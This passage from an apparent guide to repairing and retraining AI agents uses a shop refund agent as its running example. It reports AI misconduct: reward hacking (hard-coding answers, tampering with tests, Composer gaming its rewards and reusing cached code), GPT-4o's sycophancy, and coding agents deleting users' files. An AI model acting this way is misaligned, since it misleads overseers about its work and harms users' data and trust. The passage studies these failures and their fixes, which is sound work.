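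*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared a conversational agent's behaviour with its own prompt. The agent mostly followed rules that a program could check by counting. For example, 72% of its replies stayed within a two-sentence limit. It did not mostly follow rules about its manner, such as avoiding excessive agreement. "Refund the listed price of each returned item" is therefore a better instruction than "be careful with refunds".

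A tool schema defines the arguments a tool accepts. With the narrower schema, the agent could still choose the wrong item, or refund $85 in two payments by calling the tool once for each item.

The hard limit would stop that second payment if it applied to the total for the order. The limit also needs a list of returned items that the model doesn't control, such as the warehouse's record. If the agent filled in the list itself, it could include the jacket, and the limit would allow the $85. A limit also doesn't prevent refunds that are too small or never happen.

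The check before finishing would catch a missing refund, but it comes too late to stop an overpayment. So the shop should start with the schema and the limit, and use the final check to catch omissions. A prompt instruction can help the agent choose the right item, but the shop shouldn't rely on it to protect the money.

### HarnessFix on a payment request

Chen and colleagues illustrate their system with a task from AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. The agent has to request $54 through the payment app Venmo. It reads in the documentation that a request needs the other person's email address, but sends a request without one. The scaffold catches the error but records the step as a success, and the agent declares the task complete even though no payment request exists.

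HarnessFix uses language models to get from this trajectory to a patch:

1. **Structure the trajectory.** It records each step's request, response, purpose, status and effect on the environment. The payment request is step 4, with the status "success" and no visible effect. HarnessFix links it to the documentation in step 3, and links the apparent success in step 5 to the end of the task in step 6. It also links each step to the code or prompt behind it.
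2. **Find the responsible step.** It works backward from the end along these links, lists suspects and examines each one. It traces the premature finish to step 6, where the scaffold let the agent stop without evidence that anything had happened. Step 5 matters too, because the scaffold had hidden the error.
3. **Write a flaw record.** It combines this diagnosis with similar ones from other tasks. The shared flaw is that the scaffold accepts completion without evidence of an effect.
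4. **Choose permitted repairs.** From a fixed list for the affected layers, it selects a check for evidence before finishing and better logging of errors and state changes.
5. **Write the patch.** A specification names the files that the patch may edit and the behaviour it must produce. It forbids changes to the task data, the answers and the public interfaces.
6. **Validate the patch.** HarnessFix checks that the patch stays within its scope, then runs it on separate validation tasks. It accepts the patch only if the target flaw becomes less common and the number of newly broken tasks stays within a limit. It also remembers rejected patches, so that it doesn't propose them again.

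The patch shows the model the error and keeps the task open so that the model can add the missing email address to its request itself. A poorly written version could break read-only tasks, such as looking up a balance, by waiting for a change that never happens. Validation has to include some read-only tasks to catch this.

HarnessFix's diagnosis seems fairly reliable. On 80 human-labelled failures, it found the responsible step 85% of the time, compared with 55% when it worked from the raw trajectory.

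### Rewriting prompts with GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use failed trajectories to improve prompts and leave the rest of the system alone. GEPA repeats this cycle:

1. It runs an existing prompt on a small batch of training tasks.
2. The grader returns a score and, where possible, an explanation in words. For the refund agent, this might be "refunded $85, but the returned scarf cost $25".
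3. A language model reads the prompt, the trajectories and the explanations, and rewrites the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch. If the score rises, it tests the prompt on a validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates.

GEPA chooses which prompt to rewrite by finding those that score best on at least one validation task, dropping any that another prompt matches or beats on every task, and picking from the rest. It can therefore keep a prompt that handles partial returns well but does poorly on other tasks. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the researchers always rewrote the prompt with the highest average score.

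Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the same model's average from 45.2% to 54.9%. A reinforcement learning method called GRPO, which changes the model itself, reached 48.9%, although it did better than GEPA on one set of competition mathematics problems. GRPO used 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100. These benchmarks mostly involve answering questions or following instructions, so the results are weaker evidence about agents that change records over many steps.

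GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set. That prompt can still introduce new failures, so a team needs its own regression tests before release.

### Searching scaffold code with Meta-Harness

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to rewrite the scaffold. The agent can open a folder containing the code, scores and trajectories of every earlier version. It proposes a new version, and the system tests it and adds the results to the folder for the next round. In one search, the agent read a median of 82 files before each proposal.

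In a test on text classification, the proposed scaffolds had a median accuracy of 50.0% when the agent proposing them had access to full trajectories, 34.9% when it had scores and written summaries, and 34.6% when it had only scores. The summaries apparently left out details that the agent needed.

A search on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows that a reasonable repair can lower the score. The starting scaffold scored 64.4%. The coding agent first removed stray markers from the terminal output and added a way out of endless loops, but it also told the model to clean up after itself. The score fell to 58.9%.

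In its next version, the coding agent removed a confirmation step that came before finishing. It had found runs that solved the task early and then spent 15 to 40 more steps checking the result, because each check reset the confirmation. This version kept the clean-up instruction and scored 57.8%.

The coding agent then noticed that both versions shared that instruction, and suspected that the model was deleting files it still needed. It restored the old prompt but kept the changes to the markers and loops, and this version scored 63.3%. Three more attempts also fell short of the starting score. The seventh version, the best of the search, left the existing steps alone and only added a list of the installed software and available files to the first prompt.

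Changing one thing at a time was sensible, but the scores are weak evidence for the explanation. They are consistent with 90 trials per version. If so, the first drop was only five trials, and the third version was one trial below the starting score. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the final scaffold scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for the better of its two starting points. The search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, so the score doesn't show how well the scaffold would handle new ones.

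### How the methods compare

Chen and colleagues compared HarnessFix with GEPA, Meta-Harness and two other methods, using GPT-5 mini throughout. SCOPE improves prompts with the help of a memory, and ReCreate turns trajectories into reusable guidance for a type of task. The researchers divided each benchmark's tasks into training, validation and test sets, and ran the test set three times:

| | GAIA (research questions) | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
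|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training / validation / test tasks | 60 / 30 / 60 | 100 / 50 / 100 | 90 / 45 / 90 | 34 / 17 / 34 |
| Original scaffold | 43.3% | 45.3% | 36.7% | 17.6% |
| GEPA | 46.7% | 46.7% | 37.4% | 19.6% |
| SCOPE | 45.0% | 48.3% | 38.9% | 20.6% |
| ReCreate | 52.8% | 51.7% | 39.3% | 21.6% |
| Meta-Harness | 56.7% | 54.7% | 40.4% | 23.5% |
| HarnessFix | 61.7% | 57.3% | 43.0% | 26.5% |

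The methods that can edit code did better than those that only edit prompts. HarnessFix came first on all four benchmarks, but its lead over Meta-Harness was one to three test tasks per benchmark. The study reports p-values below 0.001, which is consistent with a test that treats each of the 12 benchmark runs as a separate comparison. However, repeated runs on the same tasks are not fully independent. If each benchmark counts once, winning all four gives a p-value of 1/16, or about 0.06.

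Cost matters too. Meta-Harness used 64% to 101% more tokens than HarnessFix to make its repairs, while GEPA used roughly 40% fewer.

Some repairs carried over to other models. The GAIA scaffold that HarnessFix repaired with GPT-5 mini raised the scores of four other models by 5.5 to 9.5 points. Running HarnessFix with each of those models raised their scores by 14.5 to 17.7 points. A team that changes its model should therefore keep testing its old repairs and look for new ones.

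It is less clear how much close study of trajectories helps. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) had five models improve simple scaffolds in 111 scored runs. Models that tried changes to more parts of the scaffold, such as tools, retries and context, gained more on unseen test tasks. Those that spent more of their actions reading evaluation output did worse. But only 7 of the 111 runs requested detailed trajectories, so the study barely tests careful diagnosis. The Meta-Harness experiment is stronger evidence that trajectories help because it controlled what the coding agent could see, though it covers only text classification.

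### What the acceptance check contributes

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of HarnessFix to see what each contributed:

| Version | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HarnessFix | 61.7% | 57.3% | 43.0% | 26.5% |
| No acceptance check | 55.6% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 24.5% |
| No diagnosis from structured trajectories | 51.1% | 50.7% | 38.1% | 21.6% |
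| No limits on what a patch may edit | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.4% | 18.6% |
| Prompt changes only | 50.6% | 48.3% | 37.4% | 18.6% |

Without the acceptance check, the system lost 2.0 to 6.1 points, or about one fifth to three fifths of its improvement. This is the most direct evidence here that a team should test a repair before keeping it. The check rejects both patches that don't reduce the target flaw and patches that break other tasks. The experiment removed both tests together, so it can't show how much the regression test contributed. The losses also amount to only about one to four test tasks per benchmark.

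*VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that plausible repairs often do harm. Its system alternates between training a model and changing the model's scaffold in response to failed runs. Of 44 proposed scaffold changes, 25 raised the validation score, 17 lowered it and 2 left it the same. Final scores on two benchmarks were 4.6 and 7.0 points higher when the system kept only the changes that helped than when it kept them all.

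Their check compares single scores from small sets, so some of its verdicts were probably due to chance. One accepted change had raised the number of correct answers by two out of 53. The check also uses only the total score. *AutoSaddler* (2026) instead records which cases each patch fixed, broke or left unchanged. In *VERSE* (2026), some optimisers reserve part of their testing budget for tasks that already pass.

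### When every incident adds a rule

Adding a sentence to the prompt is the easiest response to an incident. After a year of this, the shop's prompt might contain more than forty rules, including one about scarves and one about cancelled jackets.

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, measured how well models follow instructions as the number of instructions grows. They randomly combined up to 20 instructions, such as "use at most 50 words" or "mention a year", and used a program to check whether the models followed each one. The models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. With 20 instructions, the share they followed fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

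Some of this was unavoidable because random combinations can contradict each other, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. But models also failed on some pairs they could have satisfied. Having a model reorganise the list and state which rule takes priority raised GPT-5-mini's score by 11 points but made no reliable difference for Sonnet.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, with up to 160 rules, and none produced a fully compliant answer when given 80 or more. Even a model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently, would satisfy all 80 in only 1.7% of answers (0.95^80). The tests were also more demanding than the shop's conversations would be, because they applied every rule to every answer, whereas most of the shop's rules would apply to only a few conversations.

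The effect of extra instructions also depends on the model. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave models 2 to 12 instructions, some of them conflicting. Increasing the number from 2 to 12 clearly affected which instruction the model chose in only one of three model families. Placement can also matter. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%.

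Long prompts also tend to acquire contradictions. *Arbiter* (2026) examined one release of Claude Code's system prompt and found four direct contradictions. The prompt told the model to always use its to-do list tool, but never to use it when saving code changes. A model may treat the narrower rule as an exception, so a contradiction doesn't necessarily cause a failure.

Rules may not help agents finish their work, even when the agents follow them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested the instruction files that many software projects keep for coding agents. On 138 tasks, files written by developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Files written by models lowered it slightly. The agents generally followed the instructions, but the extra testing and exploration raised costs by about 20%.

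Outdated rules can do more damage. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Codex rewrote working code to match an outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. After the researchers added one sentence telling agents to follow the existing code, Codex never rewrote working code to match the file.

The shop can keep its prompt shorter by writing one rule per category, such as "act only on the items the customer names", instead of one per incident. It can also load rules only when they are relevant, as *AgentGuard* does, so that a question about delivery doesn't add the refund rules to the prompt.

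Each rule should link to the regression tests that justified it. When the developers change the model or a tool, they can rerun those tests and a sample of the others without the rule. If the pass rates don't drop over enough trials, they can delete the rule and keep the tests. The sample of other tests matters because a single rule can affect unrelated work, as Anthropic found with its instruction to write less.

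## Using failures to train the model

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each token, whereas editing prompts, tools or scaffold code changes the situation in which the model makes a decision. Training can correct a mistake in every product that uses the model, but it is slower than editing a scaffold and can damage behaviour unrelated to the failure.

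### When a failure calls for training

The wrong refund alone doesn't justify training, because the shop can prevent it with a refund tool that calculates the amount. Training makes more sense when the same mistake persists after prompt changes and appears in different products. Suppose the same model also cancels whole bookings for a travel company and deletes whole folders when someone asks it to remove one file. Each company could add its own limit, but only training would address the shared tendency.

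The model may lack a skill, such as reading a complicated price table, or a disposition, such as asking before it does something risky. Developers can test for this by giving the model all the information it needs and a clear instruction. If it still fails over many trials, a better prompt probably won't be enough.

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared changing the prompt with training the model, using airline and retail customer service tasks from τ²-bench. The researchers identified four skills that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters lacked, including passing the right arguments to tools. In one failure, the agent sent a refund to a gift card instead of the customer's credit card. The model initially passed 32.9% of the tasks. It passed 39.6% when the prompt optimiser GEPA added descriptions of the skills to the prompt, and 48.2% when the researchers trained it on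 those skills.

A company that rents its model from a provider can train it only if the provider offers that service. Otherwise, the company has to report the failure and wait for a fix, or switch to a model whose weights it can download.

### Corrected trajectories

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good output, making each token of those examples more likely. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that training on unmodified failed trajectories teaches the model to imitate their errors, so developers usually run each task several times and keep only the successes. The refund agent would supply about 17 usable trajectories from every 20 runs.

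A successful run can also contain mistakes that a later step made up for. *GeoDisaster* (2026), which trains agents to analyse disasters from maps and images, therefore replaces each wrong action with a verified action for the same state. For the refund, the corrected example would contain the customer's message, the order lookup and a call to refund $25. *Motif 3* (2026), which trains a general language model, uses a preliminary version of the model to find decisions that often go wrong, then generates related cases and collects corrected actions for those too.

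*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) changes the request instead of the action. If the agent refunds $85 to a customer who is returning only the scarf, a language model can rewrite the request so that the customer is returning everything, which makes the refund correct. Processing 3,000 trajectories this way cost $2.98, and extra checks cut the share of wrong labels from 5.9% to 2.9%. But for the shop, the method would produce more examples of full refunds, which the agent already gets right, and none of partial refunds.

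### Preference pairs at the failing step

A preference pair consists of one situation and two responses, one better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs. If x is the conversation so far, w the better response and l the worse one, the quantity that training reduces is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − log(π(l|x) / π₀(l|x))])

Here π gives the probabilities from the model in training and π₀ those from the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model in training stays to the original. The loss falls as the $25 call becomes more likely, relative to the $85 call, than it was under the original model.

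*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training web agents, advises building these pairs from single steps. In its example, two attempts reach the same page, and one sets a priority field to "High", as the task requires, while the other sets it to "Low". If the shop compared whole trajectories instead, training would also penalize the correct order lookup in the bad run.

To train on a failed run, developers first have to find the step where it went wrong. *Learning from the Irrecoverable* (2026) uses a binary search, which continues from the middle step to see whether the run can still succeed, then searches the later half if it can and the earlier half if it can't. A 64-step run takes about six rounds. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the failed run with a successful one and takes the first step where their actions differ in equivalent situations.

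They also make a second pair from the step after the mistake. In the better response, the agent notices that something is wrong and plans a recovery, while in the worse one it carries on. In the shop example, the better response would be to report the $85 payment to staff instead of telling the customer that all is well.

### Reinforcement learning on a failure category

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers don't have to write the correct actions, but they need an environment they can reset thousands of times and a grader they can trust. GRPO, a common method, runs each task several times and compares every run with the group:

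advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the refund agent runs a task eight times and gets it right seven times, with a reward of 1 for a correct refund and 0 for a wrong one. Each correct run has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65, so training pushes strongly against the wrong run.

If all eight runs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This happens in about 27% of groups when the failure rate is 15%, and in 92% when it is 1%. Training on rare failures therefore requires tasks that provoke them more often. Kang and colleagues aim for tasks that the untrained model passes 30% to 60% of the time.

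The shop could turn its incident into a family of such tasks with a program that builds a new order from each random seed:

| Part of the task | What the program varies |
|---|---|
| Order | Number of items, prices, quantities, items with similar names |
| Request | One item, several or all of them, in different wording |
| Policy | Discounts, return deadlines, items the shop won't take back |
| Action | Refund, cancellation or exchange |

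The program then works out the correct result from these choices, and the grader compares that result with the shop's records. As in the regression suite, some customers have to return everything.

*Envs-FORGE* (2026) warns that a task's instruction, solution and tests must change together. If the program adds a 10% discount but the grader still checks for the full price, a correct refund gets no reward and training discourages it. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that unchecked synthetic websites caused many failures that weren't the agent's fault. After the researchers verified the sites, most of the remaining failures came from the agent planning badly or misreading the page.

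### Keeping the incident out of the training data

The original scarf order must not be one of the training tasks. If it were, the model could learn that this customer gets $25, pass the regression test and still overpay other customers. Close copies, such as the same order with a hat instead of a scarf, are a problem too.

*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tools and policies the same in training and testing but uses different customers, orders and products. Xue and colleagues remove training tasks whose instructions mean the same as a test's. They also check for matching application settings and for overlap in the success conditions and answer files.

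Information from a test can leak into training without being copied, for example when a developer reads a failed test and writes training tasks to address it. *HERA* (2026), which improves an agent's scaffold without training its model, does not use its evaluation tasks to diagnose failures or generate new tasks.

The shop can't separate the two completely, because the whole family is based on the scarf incident. The scarf test can still show whether that failure has returned. To check whether the model now handles partial returns in general, the developers need cases that weren't used in the diagnosis, such as real requests from the following month. They could also leave exchanges out of the training tasks and test whether the improvement carries over to them.

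### Three experiments with agents' own failures

Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters, as a retail support agent. At regular intervals during training, a language model read a sample of failed and successful runs and described the recurring errors, such as choosing the wrong version of a product. A second step generated up to ten new tasks that targeted those errors. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model on a fixed set of general retail tasks. They tested every version on the retail part of τ²-bench:

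| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 66.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on general tasks | 69.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks built from failures | 74.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then general tasks | 68.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then tasks built from failures | 78.1% |

Targeting failures helped from both starting points, while training on general tasks made the fine-tuned model worse. However, supervised fine-tuning alone, on 2,872 ordinary retail trajectories, did almost as well as the failure-driven method alone. The benchmark has only 114 retail tasks, so the 5.9-point lead over general tasks amounts to about seven tasks, and the study gives no margin of error. It also didn't test whether the model got worse at anything outside retail support.

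Kang and colleagues looked for skills that were missing more often in failed runs than in successful ones. They kept a skill if this gap was at least 20 percentage points and the skill was missing in at least 10% of failed runs. For each skill, they generated a training environment and used it to train a separate adapter, a set of added weights that leaves the original model unchanged. A small gate picks one adapter for each token.

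Separate adapters for the four skills reached 48.2%, while one adapter trained on all four together reached 40.9%, barely more than the 40.3% from training on a single skill. Ordinary reinforcement learning on τ²-bench itself reached 37.8%. The method still beat GEPA, by 46.1% to 38.0%, when the researchers ran the tests three times with random sampling. The gain was smaller for a stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which rose from 50.0% to 59.1%.

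The τ²-bench result may be somewhat inflated, because Kang and colleagues don't describe using separate tasks to diagnose the failures. On SWE-bench Verified, where they did use separate tasks, the first model's score still rose from 26% to 41%. The customer service training also helped somewhat on ToolSandbox, another test of tool use, where the average score rose from 0.411 to 0.482 but the number of perfect runs rose only from 19 to 20 out of 129.

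Xue and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking to operate a computer through screenshots. Its success rate on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, rose from 41.0% to 56.7%, although it was allowed half as many steps per task as the original model. Training on preference pairs from failed runs contributed 3.2 points, about the same as training on successful runs. Most of the remaining gain came from a better set of mouse and keyboard actions, initial demonstrations and a second round of training.

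The model became worse at other tasks. Its score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, fell from 78.1 to 68.1. Xue and colleagues blame the general-purpose data they had mixed in, which lacked the long reasoning this model normally produces. This explanation is plausible because a different model trained with the same data lost only 1.5 points, but they hadn't yet tested it by retraining the first model with better data.

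### Retraining a deployed coding agent

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes the user had made while the agent was working. OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. The company also changed the prompts in its command-line tool so that the agent would ask about conflicts, and built an evaluation to measure the result.

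The vendor OwnYourAI reproduces the scores on its blog, listing 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex (higher is better). Scores had already risen from 0.66 to 0.75 across the three models before them, so the new training may not account for the whole gain.

Related failures continued in later models. In July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In the most common case, the model tried to redefine the setting that points to the user's home folder, made a mistake and deleted the folder. This mostly happened when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had measured destructive behaviour at 0.019% in internal simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 0.003% for GPT-5.5.

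At a failure rate of 0.019%, only about one in 660 groups of eight ordinary runs would contain a failure for the model to learn from. Developers can build tasks that provoke the failure, as OpenAI did with conflicting edits, but they have to think of each way it could happen. A sandbox limits the damage when the failure happens in a way they didn't anticipate.

### Training on signals from live use

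Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on what its users do. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company uses accepted and rejected suggestions to train its autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, extend this to Composer, the company's coding agent:

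1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model.
2. It turns their reactions into rewards, for example according to whether they keep the agent's edits.
3. It updates the weights and runs the new version on a set of evaluations to look for regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

A cycle takes about five hours. When Cursor compared random groups of users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The gains are small, and Cursor gives no margin of error, but they come from real users instead of simulated ones.

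Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad reward. Cursor then began to count those calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

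Fixed tests can be exploited too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the agent has to rebuild a deleted feature. In one run, the agent recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools. Using monitoring to find faults in a task is safer than making it part of the reward, because training against a detector can remove the visible sign of a behaviour without removing the behaviour.

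For Composer 2.5, Cursor also developed a way to correct a single mistake within a long run. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor adds a reminder of the available tools at that point and records how the reminder changes the model's token probabilities. It then trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the reminder. In a run with hundreds of tool calls, this gives a much clearer signal than the final reward, which one bad call would hardly affect.

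### The sycophancy rollback of 2025

User feedback can reward the wrong behaviour even when nobody is trying to cheat. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. The ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but OpenAI hasn't shown that they were the sole cause, because it didn't publish an experiment that separates the effects of the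 changes.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Scores on the standard evaluations were good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

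OpenAI then announced changes to its release process:

- Sycophancy evaluations would become part of the checks before each release.
- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, could block a release even when user tests looked good.
- Hands-on testing would carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers for an "alpha" test.

The shop would face the same problem if it used customer ratings as a reward. A customer who is refunded $85 for a $25 scarf has good reason to click thumbs-up, so training could make overpayments more common. Ratings might help the agent explain refunds more clearly, but the reward for refunding the right amount should be based on the payment records.

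### Forgetting and slow turnaround

A model can lose old abilities as it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measures it as the average fall in accuracy on M tasks that weren't the target of the training:

drop = (1/M) × Σ (accuracy before − accuracy after)

The study found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning across several tasks and models. *RL's Razor* (2025) reached the same conclusion. In its mathematics experiments, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp losses on other tasks. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, so it tends to change the model less. However, it can be slower to teach a new task, as *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found with a small Qwen model learning to answer science questions.

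Comparing results case by case on the regression suite will catch some of these losses. Developers should also test abilities the suite doesn't cover, because a suite built from refund and delivery incidents wouldn't have detected a loss like the ten points on MMMU.

Training is usually slow as well. Xue and colleagues drew their lessons from over a thousand experiments, which used more than a million hours of processor time. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, so a customer who reported a failure might have waited months for a model that addressed it. Cursor's five-hour cycle depends on a volume of live use that few companies have. The shop should therefore put the limit in its refund tool immediately and keep it after the new model arrives, because a later update could bring the mistake back.

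## Overfitting to past incidents

In statistics, a model overfits when it matches the data used to build it but does badly on new data. An agent can similarly overfit to its regression suite, passing every test built from an old incident while customers run into new problems. Sometimes a fix satisfies the test without correcting the fault, or developers have tuned so many changes on the same cases that the score no longer shows how well the agent handles new ones. The old incidents may also differ from what customers ask for now.

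### Fixes that satisfy only the test

Suppose the shop tells a coding agent to make the scarf test pass, and the agent adds a line of code that refunds $25 whenever a customer returns a scarf. The test now passes every time, but a customer who returns a $40 scarf gets only $25, and one who returns a hat may still be refunded for her whole order.

Researchers studied this problem before language models wrote code. Early program repair tools changed a faulty program repeatedly until it passed a given set of tests. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested two such tools on small student programs, using one set of tests for the repair and an independent set to judge the result. The repairs were unlikely to raise the share of independent tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break passing tests as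 to fix failing ones. Repairs were better when the tests used for the repair covered more of the program. The tools did no worse than novice programmers, who also overfitted.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found that most of the patches from three repair tools were equivalent to deleting part of the program. They then built a tool that could only delete code, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the others. The shop could "repair" its agent the same way by removing the refund tool, which would stop the overpayments but also stop all refunds.

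Modern coding agents write better patches, but they may also deliberately target the tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes agents that hard-code the expected answers or tamper with the tests. The rate depends heavily on the task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that GPT-5 cheated on 0.7% of clearly specified programming problems, while METR found a rate of 2.3% on longer tasks. Rogero also cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark.

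Telling a model not to cheat may not help. In a METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when the prompt told it to use only the methods the task's designer had intended. Training may contribute to cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks and found substantially more cheating in the one trained with reinforcement learning.

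A second model can review the patches, but it will make mistakes. In *EvilGenie*, a GPT-5 judge missed 16.7% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 1% of honest solutions. If only 0.7% of solutions are dishonest, a judge with those error rates would flag more honest solutions than dishonest ones. The disputed cases were mostly ambiguous, so a person should read them.

The method that Smith and colleagues used to measure overfitting also guards against it. The shop can give the person or coding agent writing the patch one set of partial returns to work with, then test the patch on another set they have never seen.

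### Tuning every change on the same cases

A test suite can mislead developers even if they make every fix in good faith. Suppose an edit to the shop's prompt changes the result for 10% of all requests, half for the better and half for the worse. The overall success rate stays the same. But in a suite of 200 cases, the edit would change about 20 results, and by chance it might fix 13 and break 7, which would look like an improvement.

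If f is the share of results that an edit changes and N is the number of cases, the apparent gain from a useless edit has a standard deviation of:

√(f / N) = √(0.1 / 200) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

If the developers try 20 such edits and keep the best, they will gain about 4 points on average. Rerunning the same suite won't expose the mistake, because the chosen edit does handle those 200 cases better. The developers would need new cases to find out that it is no better for customers.

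Overfitting can get worse when each edit depends on the results of earlier ones, which statisticians call adaptive reuse. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) analysed it in *The reusable holdout*. The usual guarantees for held-out data assume that nobody used those data to choose what to test, which is no longer true once developers base an edit on an earlier score. If they choose k edits in advance and test them on n cases, the largest error in their scores grows roughly in proportion to √(ln k / n). If they choose adaptively, it can grow in proportion to √(k / n). For 100 edits, √(k / n) is about five times as large as √(ln k / n).

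Dwork and colleagues propose limiting how much developers learn from each test. Their method compares the score on the open data with the score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the open score, so the developers learn almost nothing new about the held-out cases. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. In an experiment with random labels, where no classifier could beat chance, ordinary reuse of the held-out data made a classifier look clearly better than chance. The new method prevented this. But it needs a lot of data, and with 200 cases the noise could hide the differences the shop cares about.

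Later evidence suggested that reusing a test set often does less harm than this worst case. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes new test sets for two image collections that researchers had tested on for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. But models that had done better on the old tests also did better on the new ones, usually by a larger margin. If researchers had merely tuned their models to the old images, those leads should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

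This is only partly reassuring for agent developers. ImageNet researchers tested on 50,000 images, so a useless change that altered 10% of the results would typically move the score by 0.14 points, compared with 2.2 points on the shop's 200 cases. Agent developers also read their failed cases and write instructions to address them, so they can fit individual cases much more easily than if they saw only an accuracy figure.

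In the 2026 experiments on scaffold repair, HarnessFix gained 6.3 to 18.4 points on unseen tasks and Meta-Harness gained 3.7 to 13.4. Meta-Harness's 1.7-point lead on the Terminal-Bench tasks used in its own search is much weaker evidence of improvement, because a useless edit that changed one result in ten would typically move that score by more than 3 points. The gains on unseen tasks show only that the repairs carried over within each benchmark, not that they would help with a different kind of work.

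A high score can also mean a test has little left to measure. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports near-perfect results for GPT-5.2 on two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's output. Both test sets came from the same data as the training examples, and OpenAI warns that these tests don't measure how well the model resists new attacks.

### Why past failures are a biased sample

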